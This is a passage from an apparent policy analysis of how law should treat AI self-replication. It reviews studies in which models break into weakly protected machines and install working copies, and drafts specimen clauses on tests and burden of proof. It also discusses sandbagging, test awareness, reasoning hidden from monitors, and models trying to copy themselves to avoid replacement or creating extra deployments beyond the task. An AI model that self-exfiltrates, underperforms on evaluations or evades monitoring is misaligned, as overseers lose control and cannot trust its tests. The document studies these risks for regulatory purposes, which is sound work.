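Laboratory tests can underestimate ability too. Researchers often use a general harness, stop after a few hours and do not train the model for the task. Palisade did no such training, but a criminal could. The results also become outdated quickly. By December 2026, the models in the original *RepliBench* study were more than a year and a half old, and even Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest in Palisade's experiment, had several successors. A low score is therefore weak evidence that current models cannot replicate, and a high score on an undefended target does not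 show that they could replicate against real defences.

### What the October 2026 review concluded

Uuk and colleagues tried to judge how much one can conclude from this kind of evidence. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that might contribute to loss of control, including deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three of the researchers independently rated each study on whether it measured the property it was meant to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether the findings would hold outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

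They found only two studies of replication that met their criteria. One gave weak evidence that AI systems can replicate, and the other gave weak evidence that they can't. They therefore rated the property "speculative", a lower grade than they gave most of the other properties. Such a conflict can easily arise when one test gives the model a machine and another tests every step of obtaining one, as a comparison of the Fudan studies with *RepliBench* shows.

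The review appeared in October 2026 but covers systems only up to the middle of 2025, and it stresses that the evidence may lag behind current models. That gap matters here because in Palisade's test, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, produced working copies in 6 per cent of its runs, while its successor, released nine months later, did so in 81 per cent. A poor result from early 2025 does not conflict with a strong one from 2026, and may only show that the older models were worse at replicating.

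The 2026 studies would change the verdict, though perhaps by less than you would expect from their numbers. Palisade's experiment does well at measuring the right thing, since it counted a copy only if the copy answered requests. It covers only part of replication, because the agents never had to earn money or survive for long. It does poorly on whether its findings carry over to the real world. Under the review's rules, even one rating of "insufficient" makes a study speculative. If the raters judged Palisade's undefended targets insufficient, the study would be speculative despite its 29 successes in 36 runs.

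That rule is sensible for deciding how much to trust a study as a forecast of real events. It suits a legal trigger less well, because it can give the same label to a model that cannot copy itself as to one that repeatedly copies itself in an artificial setting, and a regulator needs to tell these apart. The evidence is better read as showing that some models can break into a weakly protected computer and install a working copy there, but whether they could keep doing so against real defences remains speculative.

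The published evidence may also overstate how well models can replicate. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, and they note that striking positive findings attract more attention than failures. The same bias probably affects the 2026 work. Palisade and Anthropic both investigated a danger they were already concerned about, and a paper in which no model replicated would have received much less attention.

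The review found no study of any of the eight properties that rated well on whether its results would carry over to real conditions. It says this may be impossible to achieve for the most dangerous properties under responsible research practices. It recommends more realistic test environments, independent evaluators and the reporting of incidents after release. The adaptive worm's isolated network suggests that test environments for replication could be made much more realistic before they became dangerous.

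### The part still missing

The next table shows which of AISI's four parts of replication each experiment required an agent to combine in one run.

| Test | Resources | Weights | Copying onto a computer | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RepliBench* | Separate tasks | Separate tasks | Separate tasks | Separate tasks |
| Fudan | Supplied by the researchers | Own | Yes | Not part of the main test |
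| Palisade | Broke into a machine with one planted weakness | Own for Qwen; another model's for Claude and GPT | Yes | No: the researchers ended the chain after three hops |
| Adaptive worm | Broke into machines with common weaknesses | Own | Yes; on machines without a GPU, only the agent | Ran for seven days, with no means of hiding |
| Anthropic devices | Entered through an open port | Another model's | Yes, directed from a separate server | Not tested against removal |

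No test has yet combined persistence with the other three parts, if persistence means continuing to run while people try to stop the system. The adaptive worm came closest because it kept running for a week, but the researchers were measuring its spread and gave it no tools for avoiding discovery.

In these experiments, every agent that got itself a computer in a complete run did so by hacking into one or using access that had been left open. None had to earn money to rent a computer, open an account or pass an identity check before it could copy itself. The simulated server fleet described in the previous section did pay for its own copies, but it contained no AI model. No agent in these tests has taken a closed model's weights out of a developer's data centre and then run them elsewhere.

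A test could combine the four parts inside a closed network. The researchers would supply an imitation hosting company that charges rent and checks identities, some machines with ordinary defences, and customers who pay for work. They could make bills due every few hours so that a run need not last a month. Once the agent had made its first copy, a team of defenders would try to find and delete every copy. The researchers would then report how many copies were still running when the defenders believed they had finished.

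## Whether partial success should count

Claude Opus 4 took full control of Palisade's target machine in all 36 of its runs but left a working copy behind in only two. Paragraph (4) of the specimen clause applies to a model if an agent built on it "can" replicate. That wording leaves open whether two copies in 36 runs are enough, and whether the break-ins alone should have any legal effect.

A legislature has three main options. Under a precursor rule, a duty begins when a model completes any one step of replication, such as opening a cloud account or breaking into a server. A pass-mark rule requires the model to complete a set share of the steps. A full-chain rule requires the model to get from the first step to a working copy in a single run.

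### The three rules on the same results

Air and colleagues recorded how often each model reached each of eight milestones, so a drafter can try all three rules on their data. In the table, a model passes a milestone if it got that far in at least half of the runs where it did not refuse.

| Model | Milestones passed, out of 8 | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 1 | 0% |
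| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 4 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 81% |

A precursor rule would cover all seven models, even Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, whose only milestone was finding the target's web application. A full-chain rule would cover only Opus 4.6 if it required success in half of all runs, and six models if it required a single working copy. A pass-mark rule set at half the milestones would cover the same six, so on this evidence it adds nothing to a rule that requires one copy.

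Counting milestones also misranks the models. Opus 4.5 passed more of them than Qwen3.6-27B but produced working copies half as often, because it usually failed at the last step. *RepliBench* scores can also hide a weak point. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the rise in replication scores to over 60 per cent covers 11 of the 20 *RepliBench* evaluations. The five best models of mid-2025 did well at obtaining computers and money, but poorly at copying themselves onto a computer and keeping access to it.

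Partial success can still give useful warning. If someone had run Palisade's test as each Claude model came out, they would have seen in November 2025 that Opus 4.5 had only one weak step left. Three months later, Opus 4.6 had largely overcome that weakness. A rule that required a model to complete the full chain in half of all runs would have given no warning before Opus 4.6.

### Why Anthropic set its pass mark low

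Anthropic's 2023 policy set the pass mark at half of a set of tasks, and counted one success in ten tries as passing a task. Anthropic chose this rate because it expected that a little more work could greatly raise such a model's success rate. Guan and colleagues cite a result that supports this expectation, in which Wei and others improved a 32-billion-parameter model's performance at hacking by more than 40 per cent, using the equivalent of one H100 processor for eight hours. At the rental prices Air and colleagues give, that would cost $20 to $32.

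Anthropic set the pass mark at only half of the tasks to create what it called a safety buffer. It planned to test its models each time "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts better methods, rose fourfold. A model could therefore reach a dangerous level of capability just after one test and be well past it by the next. To prevent this, Anthropic aimed for models to reach the pass mark early enough to leave a sixfold margin in effective compute. A model that narrowly missed the mark on one test would then still be below the dangerous level at the next. Anthropic did not show that passing half of the tasks corresponds to a sixfold margin.

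The policy also defined the pass mark in two conflicting ways. The main text required a "50% aggregate success rate" on the tasks, while the appendix required the model to succeed at least once in ten tries at half of them. A model that succeeded once in ten tries at three of the five tasks, and never at the other two, would pass the appendix's test with an aggregate success rate of 6 per cent (3 of 50). *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, adds another reading, in which the mark applies to any set of tasks of the right kind, not only the five in the appendix. A company can resolve such a conflict by amending its policy, but if the same words were in a statute, a court would have to choose between the readings, and the developer would argue for a reading under which its model had not passed.

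Weighting every task equally was another weakness. In the copying task, the testers added a new machine, waited for the agent to spread to it, and then shut down the earlier machines. The model passed only if its agent kept working on the new machine. The task tested both copying and survival, but it counted no more than a task to add an administration page to web software.

### How many tries the model gets

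Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, rises quickly with k. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With ten tries at a task, a model that succeeds 7 per cent of the time has about a 52 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The chance is about 10 per cent for a model with a 1 per cent success rate and about 89 per cent for one with a 20 per cent rate. A model with a 7 per cent success rate and ten tries at each of Anthropic's five tasks would therefore have about a 53 per cent chance of passing three or more and meeting the threshold.

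Pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds, may be the right measure when failures go unnoticed. An attacker who can try ten servers undetected needs to get into only one. It is the wrong measure if the first failure would alert the defenders. A statute that uses pass@k must fix k, the number of tries, because any model with a success rate above zero will eventually succeed if the testers keep trying. It must also limit the cost of each try. Anthropic allowed roughly $1,000 of inference per attempt, about the price of eight hours of an expert's time, so ten tries at each of five tasks could cost $50,000.

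### Multiplying the steps

A regulator can multiply the success rates for each step to get the rate for the whole chain if each rate counts only runs that completed the step before. The steps don't have to be independent. In Palisade's runs with the larger Qwen model, 45 of 47 agents found the target, 34 of those 45 obtained its login details, and so on down to the nine that left a working copy. Multiplying these fractions gives 9/47, or 19 per cent, because each numerator cancels the next denominator.

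*RepliBench* tests the steps separately, so multiplying its success rates to estimate the rate for the whole chain does require the steps to be independent. Under that assumption, four steps at 60 per cent each give the earlier figure of 13 per cent. If the runs that succeed at one step always succeed at the others, the model completes the chain 60 per cent of the time. The true rate could also be below 13 per cent, because testers start each step from a prepared state that an agent working alone may never reach.

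The success rates for the adaptive worm are easy to multiply incorrectly. In issue 467 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*, Clark used rates of about 80 per cent for finding a weakness, 53 per cent for exploiting it and 88 per cent for installing a copy. Their product is about 37 per cent. Guan and colleagues report 82 per cent for the first step and 88 per cent for the last. For the middle step, they report averages of 52 and 55 per cent for two classes of weakness, which weight easy and difficult machines equally, and a rate of 44 per cent counted by attempt. The 44 per cent rate already includes attempts that never found the weakness, so it should be multiplied only by the 88 per cent, which gives about 39 per cent. Multiplying by the 82 per cent as well would count the same failures twice and give 32 per cent.

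The 88 per cent figure also covers only the installation of the agent software. The worm is designed to start its own model on captured machines with GPUs, but in the 15 main runs the agents' reasoning ran on 30 GPUs that the researchers shared among the test networks. Guan and colleagues tested model installation separately, after giving the agent administrator access, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (69 per cent). If that rate also holds after a break-in, an attempt on a machine with a GPU would produce a self-sufficient copy about 30 per cent of the time (0.44 × 0.69). But no run in the study combined the break-in with the installation of a model, so a strict full-chain rule would exclude one of the most worrying results of 2026.

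The chance of eventually completing the chain also depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that must start again after every failure with one that keeps its progress. Suppose there are four steps, each with a 7 per cent chance of success, and the agent has 40 attempts, each at a single step. By the paper's formulas, an agent that starts again each time has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of finishing, while one that keeps its progress has about a 31 per cent chance.

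Real agents are somewhere in between. The worm's copies shared the passwords they found, so those passwords were not lost when one copy failed. An owner who changes the passwords after each intrusion pushes the agent back towards the start. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cite work by Højmark and others, who found that estimates built from separate steps can understate how often agents complete the whole task. A regulator should therefore use multiplied rates to decide which models need a full-chain test, but should not accept a low product in place of that test.

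### Which runs to count

GPT-5.4 produced 12 working copies in Palisade's test. Its success rate was 33 per cent (12 of 36) if refusals are excluded and 15 per cent (12 of 82) if they count as failures. A law with a threshold of 25 per cent would therefore apply to GPT-5.4 only if refusals were excluded.

A rule about ability should not count refusals as failures, because a refusal shows a model's inclination rather than its ability. AISI observes that basic techniques can remove refusals from open-weight models with few resources. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated refusals as false negatives, meaning results that miss an ability the model has, and called for testers to train the model to be helpful before testing it. If refusals counted as failures, a developer could stay below the threshold by training a model to refuse, but anyone who stole or downloaded the model could remove that protection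 by retraining it.

However, leaving refusals out does not show what would have happened in those runs. The wordings GPT-5.4 accepted may have given it a different chance of success from those it declined. Its success rate across all 82 runs would have been 15 per cent if it had failed in all 46 of the refused runs, and 71 per cent if it had succeeded in all of them. The better solution is to test a version of the model that does not refuse.

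Refusals do matter when deciding whether a closed model is safe to offer to the public, since customers get the model with its safeguards on. Anthropic's 2023 policy based the need to protect the weights on the model's underlying ability, but based readiness for release on expert tests with the safeguards in place.

Other exclusions can change the result even more. The larger Qwen model's nine copies amount to 7 per cent of all 124 runs, 19 per cent of those without a refusal, and 30 per cent of those in which it took control of the target. They amount to 60 per cent of the 15 runs in which the first agent then started the second, which does the copying. A developer would prefer the 7 per cent figure, and a worried regulator the 60 per cent figure. The two-agent set-up may be partly to blame when the second agent never starts, but the remedy is to improve the harness and repeat the test.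 Anthropic's policy was consistent with this, since it required a person to read the records of failed attempts and look for faults in the test itself.

### When copies can multiply

A full-chain success rate measures how often one agent makes one copy. Whether the copies spread also depends on how many machines each copy tries. A branching process can model this spread. If each copy tries k targets and succeeds at each with probability p, it makes kp new copies on average, and the population can keep growing only if kp exceeds 1.

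Take p as one third, which is Qwen3.6-27B's rate against Palisade's first target, and k as 4. Each copy makes 1.33 others on average, so the population can grow. It can also die out through bad luck. Let q be the chance that the line started by one copy eventually dies out. Each of the four tries must either fail, with probability 2/3, or produce a copy whose own line dies out, with probability q/3. Therefore

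q = (2/3 + q/3)^4.

The solution below 1 is about 0.43, so a population that starts from one copy dies out about 43 per cent of the time. Almost half of that risk is the 20 per cent chance that the first copy fails at all four targets. Releasing five copies instead of one would reduce the chance of extinction to about 1.5 per cent.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, that suitable targets never run out, that nobody removes any copies, and that later copies do as well as the first. Under these assumptions, growth should speed up from one generation to the next, but Guan and colleagues report that the adaptive worm's growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed as difficult machines made up more of those remaining. The worm took about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network in which every machine had a weakness.

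Palisade's results cast doubt on the last assumption, because the larger Qwen model's success rate fell from 19 per cent at the first target to 9 and then 6 per cent. If each copy tried eight targets at a constant 19 per cent, it would make about 1.5 others on average, and the population would tend to grow. With eight targets each but the falling rates, the first generation would average about 1.5 copies, the second 1.1 and the third 0.5.

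Each hop had a different target with a different weakness, so it is unclear whether the copies were getting worse. The agents broke in more often at later hops, taking full control of the first target in 64 per cent of runs, the second in 94 per cent and the third in 96 per cent. But they turned a smaller share of the machines they controlled into working copies, falling from 30 per cent at the first hop to 9 per cent at the second and 7 per cent at the third. Each new attacker started from whatever set-up its predecessor had left, which may have made the copying harder. Researchers could find out whether later copies are worse by testing every generation against the same target. Later copies may also improve, as they did in Anthropic's October experiments when earlier ones left them notes.

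The difficulty for a legislature is that k depends on how many vulnerable machines with suitable processors an agent can reach, which changes as owners buy hardware and repair faults. So no threshold based on the model alone can separate safe success rates from dangerous ones. If each copy could try 100 such machines, a success rate just above 1 per cent would be enough for growth. A rule that applies only when the model succeeds in half of all runs sets the threshold far higher than spreading requires, unless suitable targets are very scarce.

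### Early warning and ordinary work

These figures support acting on rare successes, and a precursor rule would trigger action earlier still. The main objection to such a rule is that most steps of replication are ordinary system administration. Companies open cloud accounts and install inference software every day, and Air and colleagues note that large model transfers are routine. A model that could not do these things would be of little use as a coding agent. A precursor rule would also cover more models every year. Air and colleagues cite METR's estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, an eightfold increase in a year.

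A legislature could limit the rule to suspicious steps, such as passing an identity check under a false name or breaking into a server. That would exclude many harmless models, but it would still cover models that security companies use to break into servers and find faults before criminals do. It would also miss a model that could rent computers honestly and copy itself to them.

The best way to handle over-inclusion is to grade the duties by how far the model gets. If it completed ordinary steps, the developer would only have to run a full-chain test and keep the results, so the developer of a harmless model at this grade would pay for just one test. If the model made a working copy of itself, the developer would have stronger duties, such as protecting the weights. The duties would be stronger still if that copy made another, because the number of copies could then grow without the original.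 Anthropic's 2023 policy graded testing in a similar way, allowing the company to hold back harder tests until easier ones gave warning signs.

Graded duties have costs of their own. Developers may come to treat the lowest grade as paperwork, and each extra boundary gives them something else to dispute. Boundaries stated as percentages are especially easy to dispute. Qwen3.6-27B's true rate could be anywhere from 22 to 48 per cent, so neither side could prove that the model was above or below a line at 40 per cent. It is much easier to establish that a working copy exists. The specimen clause could therefore continue:

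> **Illustration**
>
> (6) If a model completes at least half of the replication steps when its developer tests them separately, the developer must run a full-chain test of twenty tries, using a version of the model that does not refuse. The model is capable of replication under paragraph (4) if at least one try produces a working copy.

A model that succeeds in 16 per cent of tries would meet this test about 97 per cent of the time, and one that succeeds in 1 per cent would meet it about 18 per cent of the time. Some results would still depend on luck. At its rate of two copies in 36 runs, Claude Opus 4 would have had about a 68 per cent chance of meeting the test in May 2025, nine months before Opus 4.6 came out.

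## Who must prove that a model can or cannot replicate

Suppose a developer runs the twenty tries that paragraph (6) of the specimen clause requires, and none produces a working copy. The regulator suspects that a better harness would have changed the result but has no run to prove it, and the developer can't prove the opposite. If the dispute went to court, a judge would have to rule against whichever side had the burden of proof.

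### Three allocations

A statute can make the regulator prove that a model can replicate before any duty applies. For an order to strengthen security, the ordinary civil standard could suffice: proof on the balance of probabilities, or more likely than not. If the statute made it a crime to release such a model, prosecutors would have to prove the ability beyond reasonable doubt. Under either standard, the developer prevails if the evidence is inconclusive, and the public bears the risk that the model can in fact replicate.

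A statute can instead presume that a model can replicate once the regulator proves some simpler fact, such as the amount of training compute or the model's success at half of the separate steps of replication. The developer then has to rebut the presumption, and the drafter must say how much that takes. The developer might only have to produce enough evidence to raise a real doubt, after which the regulator has to prove its case, or it might have to persuade the regulator on the balance of probabilities that the model cannot replicate.

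The strictest option is to make the developer prove, before release, that the model cannot replicate. The statute could require "clear and convincing" evidence, an American standard of proof between the usual civil and criminal ones. If the developer cannot meet that standard, the model stays off the market. The developer then loses revenue and the public loses a useful model, even if it was harmless.

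The choice matters most for models with few or no successes. Suppose a statute called a model capable if it succeeded in more than 5 per cent of tries at Palisade's first target. The table applies that test to Air and colleagues' results, assuming that every success rate was equally likely before the runs began.

| Model | Working copies | Probability that the true rate is above 5% |
|---|---|---|
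| GPT-5.1 | 0 of 85 | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 47 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 | Over 99% |

Opus 4.6 counts as capable whoever has the burden of proof. With Opus 4, the regulator could prove capability on the balance of probabilities but not under the criminal standard. Neither GPT-5 nor GPT-5.1 made a copy. If OpenAI had to show with 95 per cent certainty that a model cannot replicate, it would succeed only with GPT-5.1, because Palisade has 38 more usable runs of that model than of GPT-5.

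### What 47 failures show

Under paragraph (6), one working copy is enough to prove ability, but no number of failures can prove that a model will never succeed. Failures only put a limit on how high its success rate is likely to be. Air and colleagues draw their error bars with the Wilson interval, which contains every success rate that is reasonably compatible with the results. After n runs without a success, it stretches from zero up to

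z² / (n + z²),

where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. For GPT-5's 47 runs, that gives 3.84 / 50.84, or about 7.6 per cent. A model with a true rate of 7.6 per cent would fail 47 times in a row about once in forty such tests.

The twenty tries in paragraph (6) are weaker evidence still, since twenty failures leave the upper limit at 16 per cent. A developer needs 381 failures and no successes to bring it below 1 per cent. If each try took an hour on the hardware that Palisade used for its larger Qwen model, renting the processors for all 381 would cost about $2,000 to $3,000. At the $1,000 a try that Anthropic allowed in its 2023 policy, they would cost $381,000.

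Extra runs don't fix a weakness that all the runs share. Palisade gave GPT-5 the same target and the same harness every time. The model obtained the login details in 46 of 47 runs and logged in to the target in 45, so it was failing at the later steps. With a tuned harness or extra training, it might have completed them. A finding of inability therefore depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability.

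A model can fail a test because the test is faulty. AISI describes a hacking test that its staff had misconfigured, so that no model could have solved it. A developer who wanted to show that its model lacked the ability could have reported those failures in good faith. Showing that a person or another model can pass the same test guards against this error. Palisade's results meet this condition because Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 runs against the target on which GPT-5 failed.

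### Models that recognise a test

A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To fail only when tested, it would have to recognise tests, which newer models do more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 10 to 15 per cent of behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for earlier models, according to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*.

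AISI's latest figure is much higher. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in one test from AISI's December study, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of how a model is inclined to behave. The study, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), finds that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

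A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it would outside a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic has said little about whether awareness of testing changes behaviour. In 43 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, a judge linked the model's awareness of testing to a choice it made, compared with 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic did not estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

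For replication, this awareness undermines tests of propensity more than tests of capability. A model that recognises an alignment evaluation might refrain from copying its weights only because it expects to be watched. In a capability test, the tester openly tells the model to copy itself, so recognising the test affects the result only if the model also deliberately underperforms. The evidence that models do this is weaker. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that AISI found models could sometimes underperform when prompted to, but had seen none do so spontaneously. That summary is from January, before the newest models appeared. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) suggests that a model might underperform to improve its chances of release or to avoid further training that would change its abilities or values.

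A developer with the burden of proof would have to rule out sandbagging, and reading the model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to do that. 凤凰网 reports that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out content when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Models can also solve harder problems without writing out their working. GPT-6 Astra did this with mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best.

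Training the model on the replication task is a stronger check, because the training rewards success and makes it harder for the model to keep failing on purpose. But it may also teach the model something it couldn't do before, and the developer could then object, with some justification, that the testers created the ability they reported. If someone who stole or downloaded the weights could afford the same training, the regulator should judge the model by what it can do after that training.

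### A safety case based on inability

A developer can organise this kind of evidence into a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants, and have required them for offshore oil installations since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people. A safety case sets out every assumption, so critics can challenge each one separately.

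Suppose a developer wants to release a model and argues that it is safe because it cannot replicate. That argument might rest on five claims.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The test covers every practical route to a working copy | Runs that allow break-ins, rented servers and borrowed accounts | A route nobody tested |
| The model makes no working copies | 381 failures over several targets | A broken test, or a success elsewhere |
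| The testers brought out its full ability | A version that does not refuse, extra training, the best public harness | Sandbagging, or a better harness |
| Real conditions are harder than the test | Planted weaknesses, no defences, a suitable GPU supplied | Real targets that are just as easy |
| The finding will last until the next review | A margin between the model's results and success | A new tool or further training |

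The fourth claim favours the developer. Failure against easy targets like Palisade's is stronger evidence that a model can't replicate, since a model that can't copy itself to an undefended machine is unlikely to copy itself to a defended one.

The argument as a whole is less certain than any of its five claims. If a regulator is 90 per cent sure of each claim, and the claims are independent, it can be only 59 per cent sure that all five are true. To be 95 per cent sure overall, it would need to be about 99 per cent sure of each. A model that performed as GPT-5 did in Palisade's test would fall well short of that standard, because the test used one target, an untuned harness and no extra training, and GPT-5 was already getting into the machine nearly every time.

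### Once the model has the ability

After a model makes a working copy, its developer has to argue that the model won't use the ability or that something will stop it. Anthropic made such an argument in its February 2026 risk report, which covers sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, including self-exfiltration. It relies on its experience with earlier models and on tests that found no dangerous, consistent goals. It also argues that the model could not have hidden such goals during the tests, partly because it has little ability to reason without writing its reasoning down. Monitoring and security are meant to catch anything the tests missed. Anthropic rates the remaining risk "very low but not negligible".

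This case still relies partly on inability, but now on the model's inability to fool its testers. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had early access to Opus 4.6 and found no flagrant misalignment in preliminary testing. But the model said it was being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to Anthropic's system card, as quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. AISI's results for later models make this part of the argument harder to repeat. A developer who relies on it should put more weight on safeguards that work whatever the model intends, such as limits on how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights.

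The developer of an open model can't make either argument for long, because users can retrain the model and run it beyond the reach of the developer's monitors. The developer could still argue that its model adds little to the danger, since Qwen3.6-27B can already replicate and is free to download. But each new developer could say the same about the previous developer's model, even as models kept improving. Anthropic's report assesses both the risk its models add to the risk from other developers' models and the total risk if every developer had similar models and practices. A regulator should ask for the second assessment too, because a developer can't answer it by pointing to models that are already available.

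### How the EU and medicines regulators treat doubt

The EU AI Act already uses a rebuttable presumption for systemic risk in general, but not for replication. A provider whose model passes the compute threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider may argue in that notification that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the provider cannot demonstrate this, the Commission must reject the argument, and the model remains classified as having systemic risk. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, confirms that the provider has the burden of rebutting the presumption.

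Under the guidelines, the provider's arguments must manifestly call the presumption into question, and its duties continue while the Commission considers them. Doubt and delay therefore both count against the provider. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a provider can't escape the status by showing that its safeguards have reduced the risk, although it can use the same safeguards to meet the duties that follow. Applied to replication, this would mean that the provider could rebut the presumption only by showing that the model is unable to replicate. Evidence that it monitors the model would help only later, when it has to show compliance.

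Below the compute threshold, the Commission must make the case itself. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, who need only suspect a concrete risk (European Commission, *Article 90*). The European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A provider whose model has been designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. This route may be slow to develop. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that an internal document had lowered the priority of rules on the designation criteria.

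American law shifted the burden of proof for medicines from officials to manufacturers in stages. Under the 1906 Act, officials had to prove in court that a medicine already on sale was adulterated or mislabelled. From 1938, manufacturers had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new medicine, but they could start selling it after 60 days if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Since 1962, manufacturers have needed the FDA's explicit approval.

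The FDA requires trials of an agreed design and weighs a medicine's benefits against the risks they reveal, rather than requiring proof that the medicine is harmless. A replication rule could likewise define the tests a developer must run, so that the developer knows when it has done enough. The comparison is weaker after approval, because a tablet's chemistry stays the same while a model can gain abilities when someone writes a better harness, and nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model.

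### Whether developers should have the burden

The best argument for putting the burden on developers is that they have the evidence. They hold the weights, know how they trained the model, and can train it further to see what it might do. An outsider often has only an ordinary customer's access. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings, to deal with evaluation awareness, and that without it governments may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. If a regulator with only a customer's access had to prove that a model can replicate, the developer could protect itself by testing as little as possible.

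There is also a limit to what a regulator could prove, because responsible researchers may never be able to collect fully realistic evidence. A regulator that had to prove that a model could replicate on the open internet despite real defences might have to wait until one did. Uuk and colleagues advise regulators to adjust the evidence they expect to the type of risk.

Small developers have good reason to object to bearing the burden of proof. A large company can pay for hundreds of test runs and a team to tune the harness, but a university group that fine-tunes an open model may be unable to afford either. A presumption that applies only when a model passes half of the separate steps would spare many small developers this burden. A public laboratory could run the full test for the rest, and developers of lightly modified models could rely on the original model's results unless their changes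 affected the ability to hack or complete long tasks.

Developers of open models face a harder problem, because they can't foresee every harness or round of retraining. EU law still gives them no general exemption. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that providers of open-source models with systemic risk must notify the Commission and keep the models safe and secure. Regulators have good reason to ask more of these developers before release, because they can't withdraw the weights afterwards. But a strict rule would block new models that are no better at replicating than ones already in circulation, which would deprive users of those models without making the public much safer.

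Nobody can prove with certainty that a model cannot replicate, but the law usually requires less than certainty, and a developer can show that a thorough search found no such ability. Requiring proof of inability before every release would still be a mistake. It would ban the many coding models that probably meet paragraph (4), because their developers could never honestly prove otherwise. If lawmakers want developers to prove something before release, it should be that the model is safe enough, either because it cannot replicate or because of its safeguards.

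A presumption is the better choice for deciding whether a model has the ability. It leaves most developers alone, and it asks the rest for evidence that they are best placed to produce. The specimen clause could add:

> **Illustration**
>
> (7) If a model must take the full-chain test, the regulator must presume that it can replicate until its developer shows, on the balance of probabilities, that it cannot. The developer must hand over the complete records, show that a person or another model can pass the test, and include attempts made with further training and the best public harness. A finding of inability lapses after six months, or at once if anyone shows the regulator a working copy that the model made.

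Twenty failed runs alone would not satisfy this paragraph, because they don't show how well the testers drew out the model's abilities. For a closed model, the regulator could accept a modest number of well-designed runs, since the developer can withdraw the model if the finding lapses. For an open model, the regulator should ask for closer to 381 runs.

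## Attempts to escape compared with measured ability

Paragraphs (4) to (7) of the specimen clause apply to a model because of what it can do, even if it has never tried to copy itself. A legislature could instead regulate a model only after it makes an attempt. That would exempt the many coding models that could probably replicate but show no sign of trying to. But this would work only if someone noticed the attempt, and researchers know much less about what models try to do than about what they can do.

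### What models have tried

The best-known attempts date from December 2024. Apollo Research gave models a goal, then let them discover that their operator planned to replace them. TIME reported that the models tried to copy themselves to another server in 0.3 to 10 per cent of runs, depending on the model. Their instructions had told them that nothing mattered except the goal. The attempts could not have succeeded, because Apollo had not given them access to any real weights. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, warned that small changes to a prompt can shift such results. In his experience, the figures are often wrong by half, but not usually by nine-tenths.

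Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) at Shanghai AI Laboratory looked for copying in more ordinary work. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, they put 21 models in charge of a service on a cluster and ran ten trials per model in each of two settings. In the first, heavy traffic overloaded the service. The second was the shrinking-deployment test (the "termination threat") that *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* also reports, so a regulator should not count the two publications as independent evidence. The instructions did not mention copying, but they told the agent to keep the service healthy or available, and the agent had a standard tool for adding instances.

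Zhang and colleagues' main finding is that over half of the models showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication, meaning that they made more copies than the task needed. Nearly all of the models made some copies. In the second setting, 18 of the 21 launched at least one new instance, and 11 exceeded the limit of three in at least one trial. Seven models "escaped" by creating a separate deployment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often, in seven of its ten trials. Air and colleagues describe the study as finding that over half of the models attempted self-replication, which understates how common copying was and makes it sound less innocent.

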